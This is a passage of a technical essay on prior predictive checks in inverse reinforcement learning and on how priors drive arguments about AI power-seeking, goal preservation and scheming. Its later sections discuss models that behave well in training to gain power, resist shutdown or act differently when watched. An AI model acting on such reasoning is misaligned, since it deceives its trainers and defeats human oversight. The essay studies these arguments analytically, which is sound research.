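A failed check doesn't show which assumption is at fault. If the simulated agents move aimlessly, the rewards may be too close together, $\beta$ may be too low or the decision rule may be wrong. The analyst changes one of these and repeats the check. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) calls this cycle "Box's loop" and traces it to Box. Repeating the cycle before collecting data has the advantage of not using the data more than once, as Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues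 (2020) point out in *Bayesian workflow*.

The check doesn't seem to be standard practice in IRL. Oh and Iyengar suggest choosing among the usual uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian priors based on what the observer knows or prefers about the rewards. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a uniform prior and notes that other priors could include knowledge about the domain or the demonstrator. These reasons concern the rewards, not the behaviour they lead to. Schad and colleagues work through a complete example in cognitive science, but it concerns reading times for two kinds of relative clause and doesn't involve inferring rewards.

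However, existing IRL programs already carry out most of the steps of a prior predictive check. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) starts from a sample of reward functions with their prior probabilities and uses the optimal Q-values for each. The simplest algorithm in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's paper draws reward functions and values of $\beta$ from the prior, computes a policy for each draw, and weights the draws by how well they explain the demonstrations. A programmer could turn this into a prior predictive check by simulating behaviour from the policies instead of weighting the draws.

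### Worked check: two rooms

The next two checks are illustrations that anyone can reproduce with a table of the normal distribution, not results from published studies.

An agent stands in the hallway of the three-room example and follows Boltzmann choice. The rewards of rooms A and B have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The log-odds of taking door A are

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(r_A - r_B)$$

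which have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\beta\sigma$. The agent takes door A between 5% and 95% of the time if the log-odds lie between −2.94 and 2.94. So the result depends only on the product $\beta\sigma$:

| $\beta\sigma$ | Draws in which the agent takes door A 5–95% of the time | Median probability of taking the preferred door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 52% |
| 1 | 96% | 72% |
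| 3 | 51% | 95% |
| 10 | 16% | 99.99% |

With $\beta = 1$, a standard deviation of 10 implies that 84% of agents almost always take the same door, though it may look like a modest choice because it allows for a wide range of rewards. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt describe the same effect in ordinary regression models for yes-or-no outcomes, where the probabilities concentrate near 0 and 1 if the log-odds have a standard deviation above 3. They argue that such a distribution isn't really a prior for most problems of this kind.

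The average probability of taking door A is 50% in every row because each prior is symmetric between the two rooms, so the average alone would not reveal a problem with any of these priors. The summary has to describe individual draws because the question is how decisive each agent is.

Whether the last row fails the check depends on the agent. If the agent is a person choosing between a room with tea and a room with coffee, most observers would expect some variety, so 16% is far too low. If the agent is a chess program and the doors stand for a winning and a losing move, observers should expect nearly total consistency, and the first two rows fail instead. The observer therefore has to write down the plausible values for each case.

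### Worked check: 2,048 text features

Researchers who infer the objectives of language models often describe each text by a long list of numbers taken from a network's internal states, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives every weight an independent normal prior with mean 0 and the same variance, and this check uses the same form of prior. The sizes below are illustrative.

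Suppose a reward model has 2,048 features, each standardised to have variance 1, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1. The model chooses between two texts, and the log-odds equal the difference in reward. If the texts are independent, the difference in each feature has variance 2. The log-odds therefore have a variance of about $2 \times 2{,}048 = 4{,}096$ and a standard deviation of 64. In only about 4% of pairs is the probability of choosing a given text between 5% and 95%. For the median pair, the odds in favour of the preferred text are more than $10^{18}$ to 1.

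With a single feature, the same prior gives a standard deviation of 1.41, as in the row for $\beta\sigma = 1$ above, and looks sensible. The problem comes from adding up thousands of small contributions. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues show this effect in a regression with yes-or-no outcomes. They gave each coefficient a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 and simulated 1,000 data sets for models with 2, 4 and 15 yes-or-no predictors. With 2 predictors, the average outcome could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, but with 15 it was usually close to 0 or 1.

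Correlations between the features don't help. For a given pair of texts, the standard deviation of the log-odds is the length of the vector of feature differences, and the average squared length is 4,096 whether or not the features are correlated. Two answers to the same prompt usually have much in common, which makes this vector shorter. If each feature has a correlation of 0.9 between the two texts, the standard deviation drops to about 20, but still only 12% of pairs fall in the range.

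The obvious fix is to use a prior with smaller weights. A standard deviation of about 0.023 for each weight gives the log-odds for independent texts a standard deviation of 1.5, which puts 95% of pairs in the range.

This prior implies that no single feature can matter much. If two texts differ only by one unit in one feature, the preference is typically around 50.6% to 49.4%. Suppose the model refuses to use a particular insult, and one feature detects that insult. A weight of 3 on this feature would lie 128 standard deviations from the prior mean. A different prior could set all but about ten randomly chosen weights to exactly zero and give those ten a standard deviation of 0.34. The log-odds for independent texts would still have a standard deviation of 1.5, so both priors would pass the same check, but they would make very different predictions about texts that differ in one respect.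 A second check, using pairs of nearly identical texts, would distinguish the two priors.

All simulated agents also have preferences of the same overall strength. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt warn that many independent normal parameters together lie close to the surface of a sphere, even though each looks uncertain on its own. Before the weights are shrunk, the length of the weight vector is about 45, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Afterwards it is about 1.06, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Shrinking the weights lowers the decisiveness implied by the prior from extreme to moderate, but still leaves almost no uncertainty about it. An observer who doesn't know how decisive the model is should give the weights' common standard deviation its own prior.

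### Repairing a prior

Rescaling fixed the worst fault in both examples. It can't fix a prior with the wrong shape, and the analyst still has to decide whether to reduce $\sigma$ or $\beta$. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf avoid that choice by using a Dirichlet prior, under which all the rewards are positive and sum to 1. The rewards then express only the relative worth of the states, and $\beta$ alone determines how decisive the agent is. The fixed total is a convention, like the economists' anchor action.

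Observers can also set a prior by asking people what they expect to happen. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues note that experts usually find it easier to judge measurable quantities than unobservable parameters. Suppose an expert says that half of all agents in the hallway would take their preferred door more than 80% of the time. The median size of the log-odds must then be $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. For a normal prior the median size is $0.954\,\beta\sigma$, so $\beta\sigma = 1.45$.

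The analyst should then tell the expert some other consequences of the prior. This prior implies that about 15% of agents take the same door more than 95% of the time. If the expert thinks 30% is more realistic, no normal prior with mean 0 can match both this judgement and the earlier one. A distribution with heavier tails could, and the analyst has learned something about the agents that the expert knew but had not said.

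Judgements about one environment, like behaviour, leave part of the prior undetermined. In the cat example, the analyst can determine this part by also asking an expert how often the cat would push the locked flap, then converting the answer into a prior for the difference in value between the kitchen and the garden.

When a problem has too many parameters for such questions, the analyst can choose a target distribution for the outcomes and look for a prior over parameters that comes close to it. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues recommend working from outcomes to parameters, and add that a joint prior can produce sensible predictions that independent priors could not. For the two rooms, suppose the target is a uniform distribution for the probability of taking door A. The log-odds then have a standard deviation of 1.81, which a normal prior matches when $\beta\sigma = 1.28$. The resulting distribution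 is close to the target, with 89.5% of draws between 5% and 95%, compared with 90% under the target. In larger problems, a computer would adjust the prior's parameters, simulate policies, measure how far they are from the target and repeat.

The analyst still has to choose the target. Treating every probability as equally likely is another use of the indifference principle, and adding a second door to room A would change what it implies. A prior fitted to a target in one environment can also make odd predictions in others, as Lazzati and Metelli's did, so the analyst should check it in environments not used to fit it.

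The remaining option is to learn the prior from other agents. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf assume that each demonstrator has its own reward function, and that all these functions come from one unknown distribution. The observer starts with a prior over such distributions, known as a hyperprior. Their algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a candidate distribution over rewards and reliability from the hyperprior.
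2. For each demonstrator, draw a reward function and a $\beta$ from this candidate and compute the policy.
3. Calculate how probable each demonstrator's actions are under its policy.
4. Multiply these probabilities together to get the candidate's weight, and repeat with new candidates.

Candidate distributions that typically produce agents like the ones observed get most of the weight. Empirical Bayes, which takes less computation, keeps only the best-fitting distribution, but it ignores the uncertainty about which distribution is right. This uncertainty can be large when there are few demonstrators.

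For instance, if a hundred people have walked through the hallway many times and their log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, the observer has good evidence that $\beta\sigma$ is about 1.4 for people like them. But the next agent, such as a model trained by another company or by a new method, may not come from the same distribution, and the observer has to judge this without data on that agent. Learning from other agents also adds no information about rewards that their behaviour did not reveal. If none of the hundred people could enter room D, the learned prior for its reward is still the hyperprior.

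### What a check can miss

A prior can pass a check in one environment and make absurd predictions in another. Suppose two observers know exactly how the cat behaves when the flap works. Both give the values of the kitchen and the garden independent normal priors with mean 0, but one uses a standard deviation of 1 and the other uses 10. Their predictions for the working flap are identical, so no check in that environment can distinguish the priors. If the flap is locked, the cat pushes it between 5% and 95% of the time in 89% of draws from the narrower prior, compared with 18% of draws from the wider one.

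The observer can fix this by simulating the locked flap too. An advantage of checking the prior is that the observer doesn't have to lock a real flap or wait for someone else to do it. The observer can close each room in turn, swap the rooms behind the doors or change the discount factor, though each change requires solving another planning problem for each draw. But somebody must think of the change first. A robot designer who never thought of lava when testing a reward function may not think of it when testing a prior either. Generating environments at random helps only if the generator includes the kind of change that matters.

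A deeper objection is that observers' expectations about an unfamiliar AI system, unlike their intuitions about cats and shoppers, may be no better than the prior they are supposed to test. If a simulated system behaves strangely, real systems of that kind might too, so an observer who rejects the prior for this reason is replacing one guess with another.

The objection is strongest against detailed expectations and weaker against modest ones. A system that has passed a long series of tests can do the tasks in those tests, so a prior under which most simulated systems fail them is wrong, however alien the system's motives are. Without such firm evidence, several people can write down their expectations separately before seeing any simulations. If their answers differ widely, they have no agreed standard, and one person finding a prior odd doesn't justify rejecting it. The simulations are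 still useful in that case, because people can argue productively about whether 96% of a model's preferences are likely to be almost absolute, even if hardly any of them could argue about whether the weight on feature 1,307 should have a variance of 1.

Checking a prior by sampling reward functions from it can miss behaviour that is rare but important. If one reward function in 10,000 leads to serious harm, a check with 1,000 draws has a 90% chance of including none of them. It takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and each draw requires planning.

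Targeted sampling can reduce this cost enormously. Suppose room A is worth 0 and entering room B would be harmful. The prior for the agent's own reward in B is normal with mean −4 and standard deviation 1, and a perfect optimiser standing in the hallway enters B only if this reward is above 0. That happens in about 1 draw in 32,000. Instead of sampling from the prior, draw $r_B$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that half the simulated agents enter B. Then weight each draw by the ratio of the two densities:

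$$\frac{p(r_B)}{q(r_B)} = \exp(-4\,r_B - 8)$$

Here $p$ is the prior and $q$ is the distribution used for sampling. The average weight over all draws, counting harmless draws as 0, estimates the probability of harm under the prior. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of this estimate is about 7% of the true value. Sampling from the prior would need about seven million draws to be as precise.

This works because it is obvious which rewards lead to harm. In a large environment, the analyst may have to search for them, for example by adjusting a reward function step by step until the resulting policy does something harmful. A search can show that the prior includes dangerous reward functions, but the analyst also has to work out their weights to know how probable they are. If a search finds none, it may have missed them.

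Finally, an observer who keeps revising a prior until the simulations look familiar may rule out the truth. Suppose the observer finds the agents with $\beta\sigma = 10$ too decisive and reduces the product to 1. Agents that take one door more than 99.9% of the time then fall from 62% of draws to about one in a million. If the real agent is one of them, a long record of its choices in the hallway will eventually correct the mistake there, but not in places where the observer has no data.

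Gabry and colleagues advise keeping some probability on extreme but plausible data, which is a partial safeguard. For example, the observer could give the new prior a weight of 90% and the old one 10%. About 88% of draws would then fall between 5% and 95%, and 6% would still be agents that almost never change their minds. Recording every revision and the reason for it also helps. Someone else can assess a specific reason, such as "the agent can't know what is behind door B". A note that "the results looked odd" is less useful because it might describe either a fault in the prior or the first sign of a real surprise.

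## Arguments from priors over the goals of advanced AI

Warnings about advanced AI often take the form "most goals would lead an AI to do X", where X might be gathering resources, resisting shutdown or deceiving the people who train it. Such an AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can infer its goals from its behaviour. The warning is a prediction from a prior over goals, like the earlier prediction that the agent in the three-room example will go Right with probability 2/3. It therefore depends on a prior, a decision rule and an environment, which people giving such warnings don't always state.

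### Power as a means to most ends

The best-known claim of this kind is the instrumental convergence thesis. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His examples were staying alive, keeping the same final goals, becoming smarter, and acquiring technology and resources. Later writers often group these together as seeking power.

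Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into theorems about Markov decision processes. Two philosophers have since examined it with the tools of decision theory: Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Their assumptions differ:

| | Prior over goals | Decision rule | Environment |
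|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Any prior, compared with versions of it that shuffle the states | Perfect optimisation | Finite, with certain symmetries |
| Gallow | How much the agent likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes any other | Expected utility maximisation | Any one-off decision, and some sequential ones |
| Tarsney | Any prior that treats all outcomes alike and rules none of their possible values out | Expected utility maximisation | Any finite decision tree |

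### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues compare a reward function with its permutations, which assign the same numbers to different states. In the three-room example, their argument runs as follows:

1. Take a reward function that makes Left the better move, such as 1 for room L, 0 for A and −1 for B.
2. Swap the rewards of L and A. Room A is now worth 1, so Right is better.
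3. The same swap turns every reward function that favours Left into one that favours Right, and it never turns two of them into the same one. So at least as many permutations favour Right as favour Left.
4. Reward functions that give room B the largest reward also favour Right, and the swap never produces them from one that favours Left. Right therefore has a strict majority.

Of the six ways to distribute 1, 0 and −1 among the rooms, two favour Left and four favour Right.

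The argument needs a symmetry in the environment. When we swap the labels of some pairs of states, the options that remain after one action must include all those that remain after the other. The three-room example lacks this symmetry because room A takes one step longer to reach than room L. With rewards of 1, 0.99 and 0.98 and a discount factor of 0.9, all six ways of assigning the rewards to the rooms favour Left, since the extra step reduces the discounted reward by 10%. A separate theorem covers the example for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, because only the final room matters to them.

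The count gives every permutation equal weight, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice. If the prior treats all states alike, shuffling them doesn't change it, and the result then holds as an ordinary probability. But if the designers trained the agent to go to room L, an observer might use independent normal priors with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 2 for L and 0 for the other rooms. Under this prior, the agent goes Left 87% of the time. The theorem still holds, because moving the mean of 2 to A or to B gives a prior under which the agent goes Right 93% of the time, so Right is more likely under two of the three priors. However, an observer who knows what the designers were aiming for has no reason to count those two.

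Turner and colleagues similarly concede that, although an arbitrary reward function should be expected to favour power in these environments, designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

In the theorem's application to AI safety, shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. An agent that stays on can reach many other states, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, for the same reason that an agent facing $K$ rooms behind the hallway goes Right with probability $K/(K+1)$. In Pac-Man, a player who dies immediately can reach only one final state, while a survivor can reach thousands. Most reward functions therefore favour surviving for now, although few of them resemble the game's score.

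"Power" is also a technical term here. A state's power is roughly the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get from there on, averaged over the prior. With rewards uniform between −1 and 1, room L has a power of 0 and the hallway has a power of 1/3, because from the hallway the agent can choose the better of two rooms. Seeking power in this sense isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

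*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) drops the assumption of perfect optimisation and requires only that the decision procedure be "retargetable", which means, roughly, that moving the rewards to other outcomes redirects the agent towards them. Any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes qualifies. An agent that compares only the rewards one step ahead does not qualify, because it ignores later outcomes.

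That short-sighted agent shows how a check on present systems could mislead. With nine rooms behind the hallway and the usual uniform prior, it goes Right half the time, compared with 90% for an agent that plans to the end. An auditor who tested only the short-sighted agent would find no tendency to keep options open, and would be wrong to expect the same of a more capable successor, even one with the same goals. Tests of present systems can still provide evidence against the prior. If these systems keep their options open only when the task calls for it, their training evidently didn't give them goals resembling random draws. But the tests can't show how a system with the same goals would behave if it could find more ways to achieve them.

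### Desires drawn at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about its desires. He grants for the sake of argument that Sia has desires and that they resemble random draws, though he thinks it is fair to suspect that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want that task done.

Gallow also argues that even if power might be useful to Sia once she had it, it doesn't follow that she would rationally pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's version of the argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

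In Gallow's model, an AI called Sia assigns a number to each possible way the world could turn out. Our prior treats these numbers as independent, with the same mean and symmetric distributions around it. He proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two options. For example, if she can only gather resources or leave them alone, she is as likely to prefer one as the other.

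He does find three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** Averaging over several outcomes pulls an option's expected utility towards the mean, so an uncertain option is less often the best (and less often the worst). The effect can be small. If the desires are normally distributed, and Sia has two options with certain outcomes and one that is a coin flip between two others, she picks the coin flip about 30% of the time instead of 33%.
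- **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and so on through a long series of prizes. She will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be her favourite.
- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them in a way that will make her choose $a$. Even if she cares about whether her desires change, keeping them gives her two possible worlds to choose from and changing them gives her one. This is the three-room example again, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

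Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. A bias towards more choices can even work against survival. In one example, an agent called Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If there are at most ten rounds, ten of her eleven possible plans begin with roulette. Gallow concludes that, all else being equal, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, at least if she sticks to the plan she makes at the start.

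Gallow's paper and Turner and colleagues' work conflict less than their titles suggest. Both approaches give Right a probability of 2/3 in the three-room example, and the main disagreement would be about how many real decisions resemble it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) interprets Gallow's result as showing that arguments about power need more substantive assumptions about artificial agents, and suggests that some of these may concern their architecture. Even the third bias is open to dispute, since Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

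Gallow's prior fails a simple prior predictive check. Suppose Sia chooses tea or coffee every day for ten days. There are 1,024 possible sequences, each belonging to a different possible world, and the prior makes each equally likely to be her favourite. The probability that she has the same drink every day is therefore about 0.2%. People, animals and current AI systems behave far more regularly. One could fix the prior by giving Sia desires about drinks instead of whole histories, but then someone has to decide which features of the world she cares about. Checking current systems can show that their preferences follow some such features, but not which features a more capable system would care about.

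### When more power has no clear meaning

Some of the earlier theorems assume that the agent's total reward is a discounted sum of rewards over time. Tarsney allows any utility function over final outcomes and finds that power, in several senses, is a convergent goal. But he also proves that no convergent goal, including power, ranks all the options an agent might face.

A prior that treats all outcomes alike doesn't always determine how likely an agent is to make a given choice. Suppose Left leads to room L for certain, and Right leads to room A or B with equal probability. The agent goes Left if L is its favourite room and Right if L is its least favourite. If L comes second, the choice depends on whether L is closer in value to the best room or to the worst. The probability of Left can therefore be anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, depending on how the prior spreads utilities.

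The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent can get near-absolute power. If we scale the agent's utility function so that the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, an option that lets it bring about whichever outcome it likes with 99% probability is worth at least 0.99, whatever its goals are. The agent would choose another option only if that option were worth at least as much, and few ordinary options are. Present systems rarely have an option that gives them this much power, so testing them provides little evidence about the case where the prediction from Tarsney's result is strongest.

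### The counting argument for scheming

Scheming means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers models that pursue goals coherently, are somewhat better than humans and understand how they are being trained (situational awareness). He estimates a probability of about 25% that such a model, if trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks, will perform well in substantial part because it is seeking power. One reason to do so would be to stop training from changing its goals.

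His strict counting argument has four steps:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, such as wanting to do the task well or wanting the reward itself.
2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals, provided they extend beyond the current episode (the period over which training pushes the model to do well).
3. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers get high reward.
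4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, which he calls hazy. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training won't produce one. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

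The conclusion from counting goals again depends on which possibilities are treated as equally likely, as a version of the three-room example shows. Suppose evaluators reward the agent for entering room A, and will let it out of the building if it does so reliably. One possible agent wants to be in room A, and a hundred others each want a different thing outside. All 101 enter A every time, so observing this behaviour doesn't change their relative probabilities. An observer who considers the 101 goals equally likely is 99% sure that the agent wants something outside. An observer who considers it equally likely that the agent wants to stay or to leave gives this a probability of only 50%.

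For the count to matter, one also has to know how likely training is to produce each goal:

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})} = \frac{N_s\, w_s}{N_n\, w_n}$$

Here $N_s$ and $N_n$ are the numbers of schemer and non-schemer goals that get high reward, and $w_s$ and $w_n$ are the average probabilities that training produces a given goal of each kind. If there are 1,000 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, but training is 10,000 times more likely to produce a given non-schemer goal than a given schemer goal, the probability of a schemer is about 9%. The strict argument reaches its conclusion only by assuming that $w_s$ and $w_n$ are roughly equal.

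The second step also assumes that scheming is a good strategy for many goals, which Carlsmith doubts for several reasons. Training might keep changing the model's goals even if the model plays along. The model might never get enough power to make the effort worthwhile. A schemer also has to work out how good behaviour serves its distant goal and look out for chances to escape, which could lower its performance. Carlsmith guesses that this loss of performance outweighs any benefit from the simpler goals that scheming allows, and suggests that developers could increase the loss by putting models under time pressure.

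### A parallel argument about overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for the AI Optimists blog. They construct an argument of the same form about overfitting, which is when a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Only a few functions generalise correctly, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything with new examples, so more functions overfit than generalise. By this reasoning, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

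Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function drawn at random from all those that fit the training problems would have a 1/19,999 chance of getting each remaining problem right, so its expected score on them would be about 0.005%. But networks trained on this task generalise.

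Networks can fail in the way the counting argument predicts. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that did almost perfectly on the training data but no better than chance on new data. These bad networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, so training must favour the good ones in some way that a simple count leaves out.

Belrose and Pope blame the indifference principle, which they argue works for dice only because people make dice to land on each side equally often. Applied to a die's final orientation in space, it would predict that dice often come to rest on a corner. They consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle only to whatever explains everything else. If a model's goals explained its behaviour, this might justify counting goals but not functions, and the parallel with overfitting would no longer hold.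 However, they think goals are usually just our way of summarising behaviour, so behaviour is more fundamental than goals.

Their example is a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible operation plans and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. A wider search would find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It wouldn't lead the system to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling operations, even though one might describe the system's goal as avoiding lawsuits. A system's behaviour depends on the rest of its decision procedure as well as on any objective inside it, and someone who counts goals assumes that this procedure pursues any goal equally well.

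Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parallel argument alone can't support such a low figure. It shows that step 4 of the strict argument is unreliable, but confidence that training won't produce schemers requires evidence that training works against them. Belrose and Pope mention some evidence of this kind but leave the details for a later essay. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can escape.

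### What to count

Carlsmith replied in the comments on the essay that a count can still justify taking a hypothesis seriously when one knows little else. If Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, it is reasonable to suspect that he went to a Chinese one. Suppose we then learn that he also went golfing, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. Counting would have misled us about that activity, but this is hardly a reason to be confident that he avoided Chinese food. Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh any count, just as learning that Bob loves Mexican food would outweigh the number of Chinese restaurants.

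The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected in the same discussion that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He prefers to count programs for a universal computer, which leads to the simplicity prior described earlier, where each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. This count doesn't predict overfitting, because Belrose and Pope calculate that an arbitrary function for the addition task takes about 179 megabytes to write down, while a program that adds takes a few lines.

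Belrose answered that a prior so strongly biased towards short programs is no longer a form of indifference, and that neural networks are too unlike universal computers for such a prior to be a useful guide. Hubinger accepted that one should use whatever prior comes closest to real training and can still be analysed. Counting a network's parameter settings is closer to real training, and can give very different results from counting functions. For the single-unit network described earlier, counting functions gives the rule "exactly one of the two" a probability of 1/16, but counting parameter settings gives it zero.

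These replies protect the counting argument from the comparison with overfitting, but they make it less clear why there might be more schemers than it was when counting goals or functions. If one counts programs, the answer depends on whether a schemer's simpler goal saves more bits than its extra reasoning adds. If one counts parameter settings, proponents have to show that a larger share of settings produces schemers than non-schemers, which is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

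Tests on present systems could help here, for example by measuring how training trades off simple goals against extra reasoning. Researchers could refute the prediction about overfitting by giving trained networks new problems, but such tests can't rule out scheming, because a competent schemer would also pass them as long as it believed that failing would reduce its power. Researchers would need to see how the system behaves when it has a real chance to take power, and nobody can safely test that in advance.

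### Priors over behaviour

Training affects a model's goals only through its behaviour. It may therefore be more natural to put a prior on behaviours than on goals, and a sensible prior over behaviours can look strange when translated into goals. In the three-room example, assigning equal probabilities to the four policies meant suspecting that the agent prefers room L. Similarly, "do the task, then stop" is a simple habit but an oddly specific goal, because the agent would have to want this task done during this session and care about nothing that happens afterwards. Very few possible goals are like this, even though the habit may be among the most common.

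This weakens one reason to expect harmful goals without giving us reason to expect harmless ones. Nobody can yet describe the prior over behaviours that training produces, especially for situations unlike those in training, and our ignorance of that prior is not evidence that it is benign.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, tries to do better by starting from the causes that might give an AI its goals. He considers Agent-3, an imagined system that does the work of human research engineers at an AI company, and lists six possibilities:

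| What Agent-3 might pursue | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|
| The goals in its written specification | The company trains it to follow this text | Training may reward it for appearing honest instead of being honest |
| What its developers intended | It understands their intentions | The specification is clearer and plays a more direct part in training |
| A distorted version of either | Some parts are easier to train than others | A misaligned AI may not think in terms of the specification at all |
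| Reward itself | Trying to get rewarded may be the best way to get rewarded | People don't usually end up like this |
| Proxies for reward, such as knowledge or power | Many proxies lead to high reward in training | So do the intended goals |
| Something else | Most possible goals are in this group | It is hard to explain how the AI would acquire any particular one |

The last row gives a counting argument and its main weakness. Kokotajlo also allows for mixtures, in which the AI weighs several goals against each other or pursues different goals in different circumstances. He says he and his colleagues are extremely uncertain.

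In the behavioural selection model for predicting AI motivations, a motivation becomes influential if it causes behaviour that training selects. Among motivations that do this equally well, influence depends on the prior. In a toy version, each round of training multiplies a motivation's weight by the reward it earns. Suppose schemer motivations start with 1,000 times the weight of all others, because there are so many of them, but earn 1% less reward because of their extra reasoning. After 500 rounds, they outweigh the others by only about 7 to 1, and after 1,000 rounds, the others outweigh them by 23 to 1. If scheming doesn't reduce reward, or begins only late in training, the initial weights matter much more.

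Researchers can test explanations of this kind on present systems. They can create situations in which the specification and the reward conflict and see which one a model follows, or change what training rewards and see whether the model's motivations change too. The results may not carry over to a more capable model that notices it is being tested, because a model that follows the specification only when someone is watching would give the same answers as one that always follows it.

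A clean test record is weaker evidence against scheming the more competent a schemer would be. If a schemer would give itself away in 1% of tests, 300 tests without a slip reduce the odds of scheming by a factor of about 20. If it would give itself away in 0.01% of tests, the same record reduces the odds by only 3%.

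## Inferring the objectives of language models

An observer can collect almost unlimited behaviour from a language model, and its developers know how they trained it. Several research groups have therefore tried to infer a model's objectives from its text. In the IRL experiments described here, the researchers trained small models on a reward they had chosen, so that they could compare the reward they inferred with the real one.

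### A language model as an agent

To use IRL, the observer must first decide what counts as a state and what counts as an action. A language model writes one token at a time, so the state can be the text so far and the action the next token. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) set up the problem this way in *Insights from the Inverse*, although the reward they infer scores whole outputs. Bou and colleagues, who developed the Alignment Auditor, use a simpler one-step version, called a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the state and the complete answer is the action.

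With only one step, very little ambiguity from potential shaping remains. Suppose training turned a base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ into $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{base}}\exp(\beta r)$, as in the standard theory. Solving for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

If $\beta$ is known, the reward is known up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the choice between answers. The token-by-token version leaves more of the reward undetermined, because moving reward from the end of an answer to its first word doesn't change what the model writes, as long as the total for each complete answer stays the same.

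However, a one-step analysis treats whatever the model writes as an end in itself. In the three-room example, this means giving Left and Right their own rewards and ignoring the rooms. An agent that goes Right to reach room A would seem to like going Right, and the observer would wrongly expect it to keep going Right after someone closed room A. Similarly, a model might be polite because training rewarded politeness or because politeness helps it get something later in the conversation. Bou and colleagues argue that longer horizons often don't matter when a model writes a single reply. This is reasonable for the 20-token texts they study, but much less so for a model working through a task with many steps. Arguments about power-seeking and scheming concern later consequences, which a one-step reward doesn't represent.

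Both groups also let the reward depend only on the answer. The answer "Yes" then gets the same score whatever the question was.

### Recovering a toxicity reward

Joselowitz and colleagues trained two small open research models, Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a reward that penalised toxic text, and then tried to recover this reward. Their method, maximum-margin IRL, returns a single reward function, chosen to score the trained model's non-toxic outputs well above the original model's toxic ones. This function is a weighted sum of numbers from the network's internal state, and the method learns only the weights.

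On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues report that this was slightly better than the reward model used in training. This is a good result for detecting toxicity, but it is odd if the recovered rewards are meant to copy the original, because a perfect copy would make the same mistakes. One likely reason is that the method received examples already sorted by toxicity, with 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences in each pass. The sorting supplied the distinction that someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to discover.

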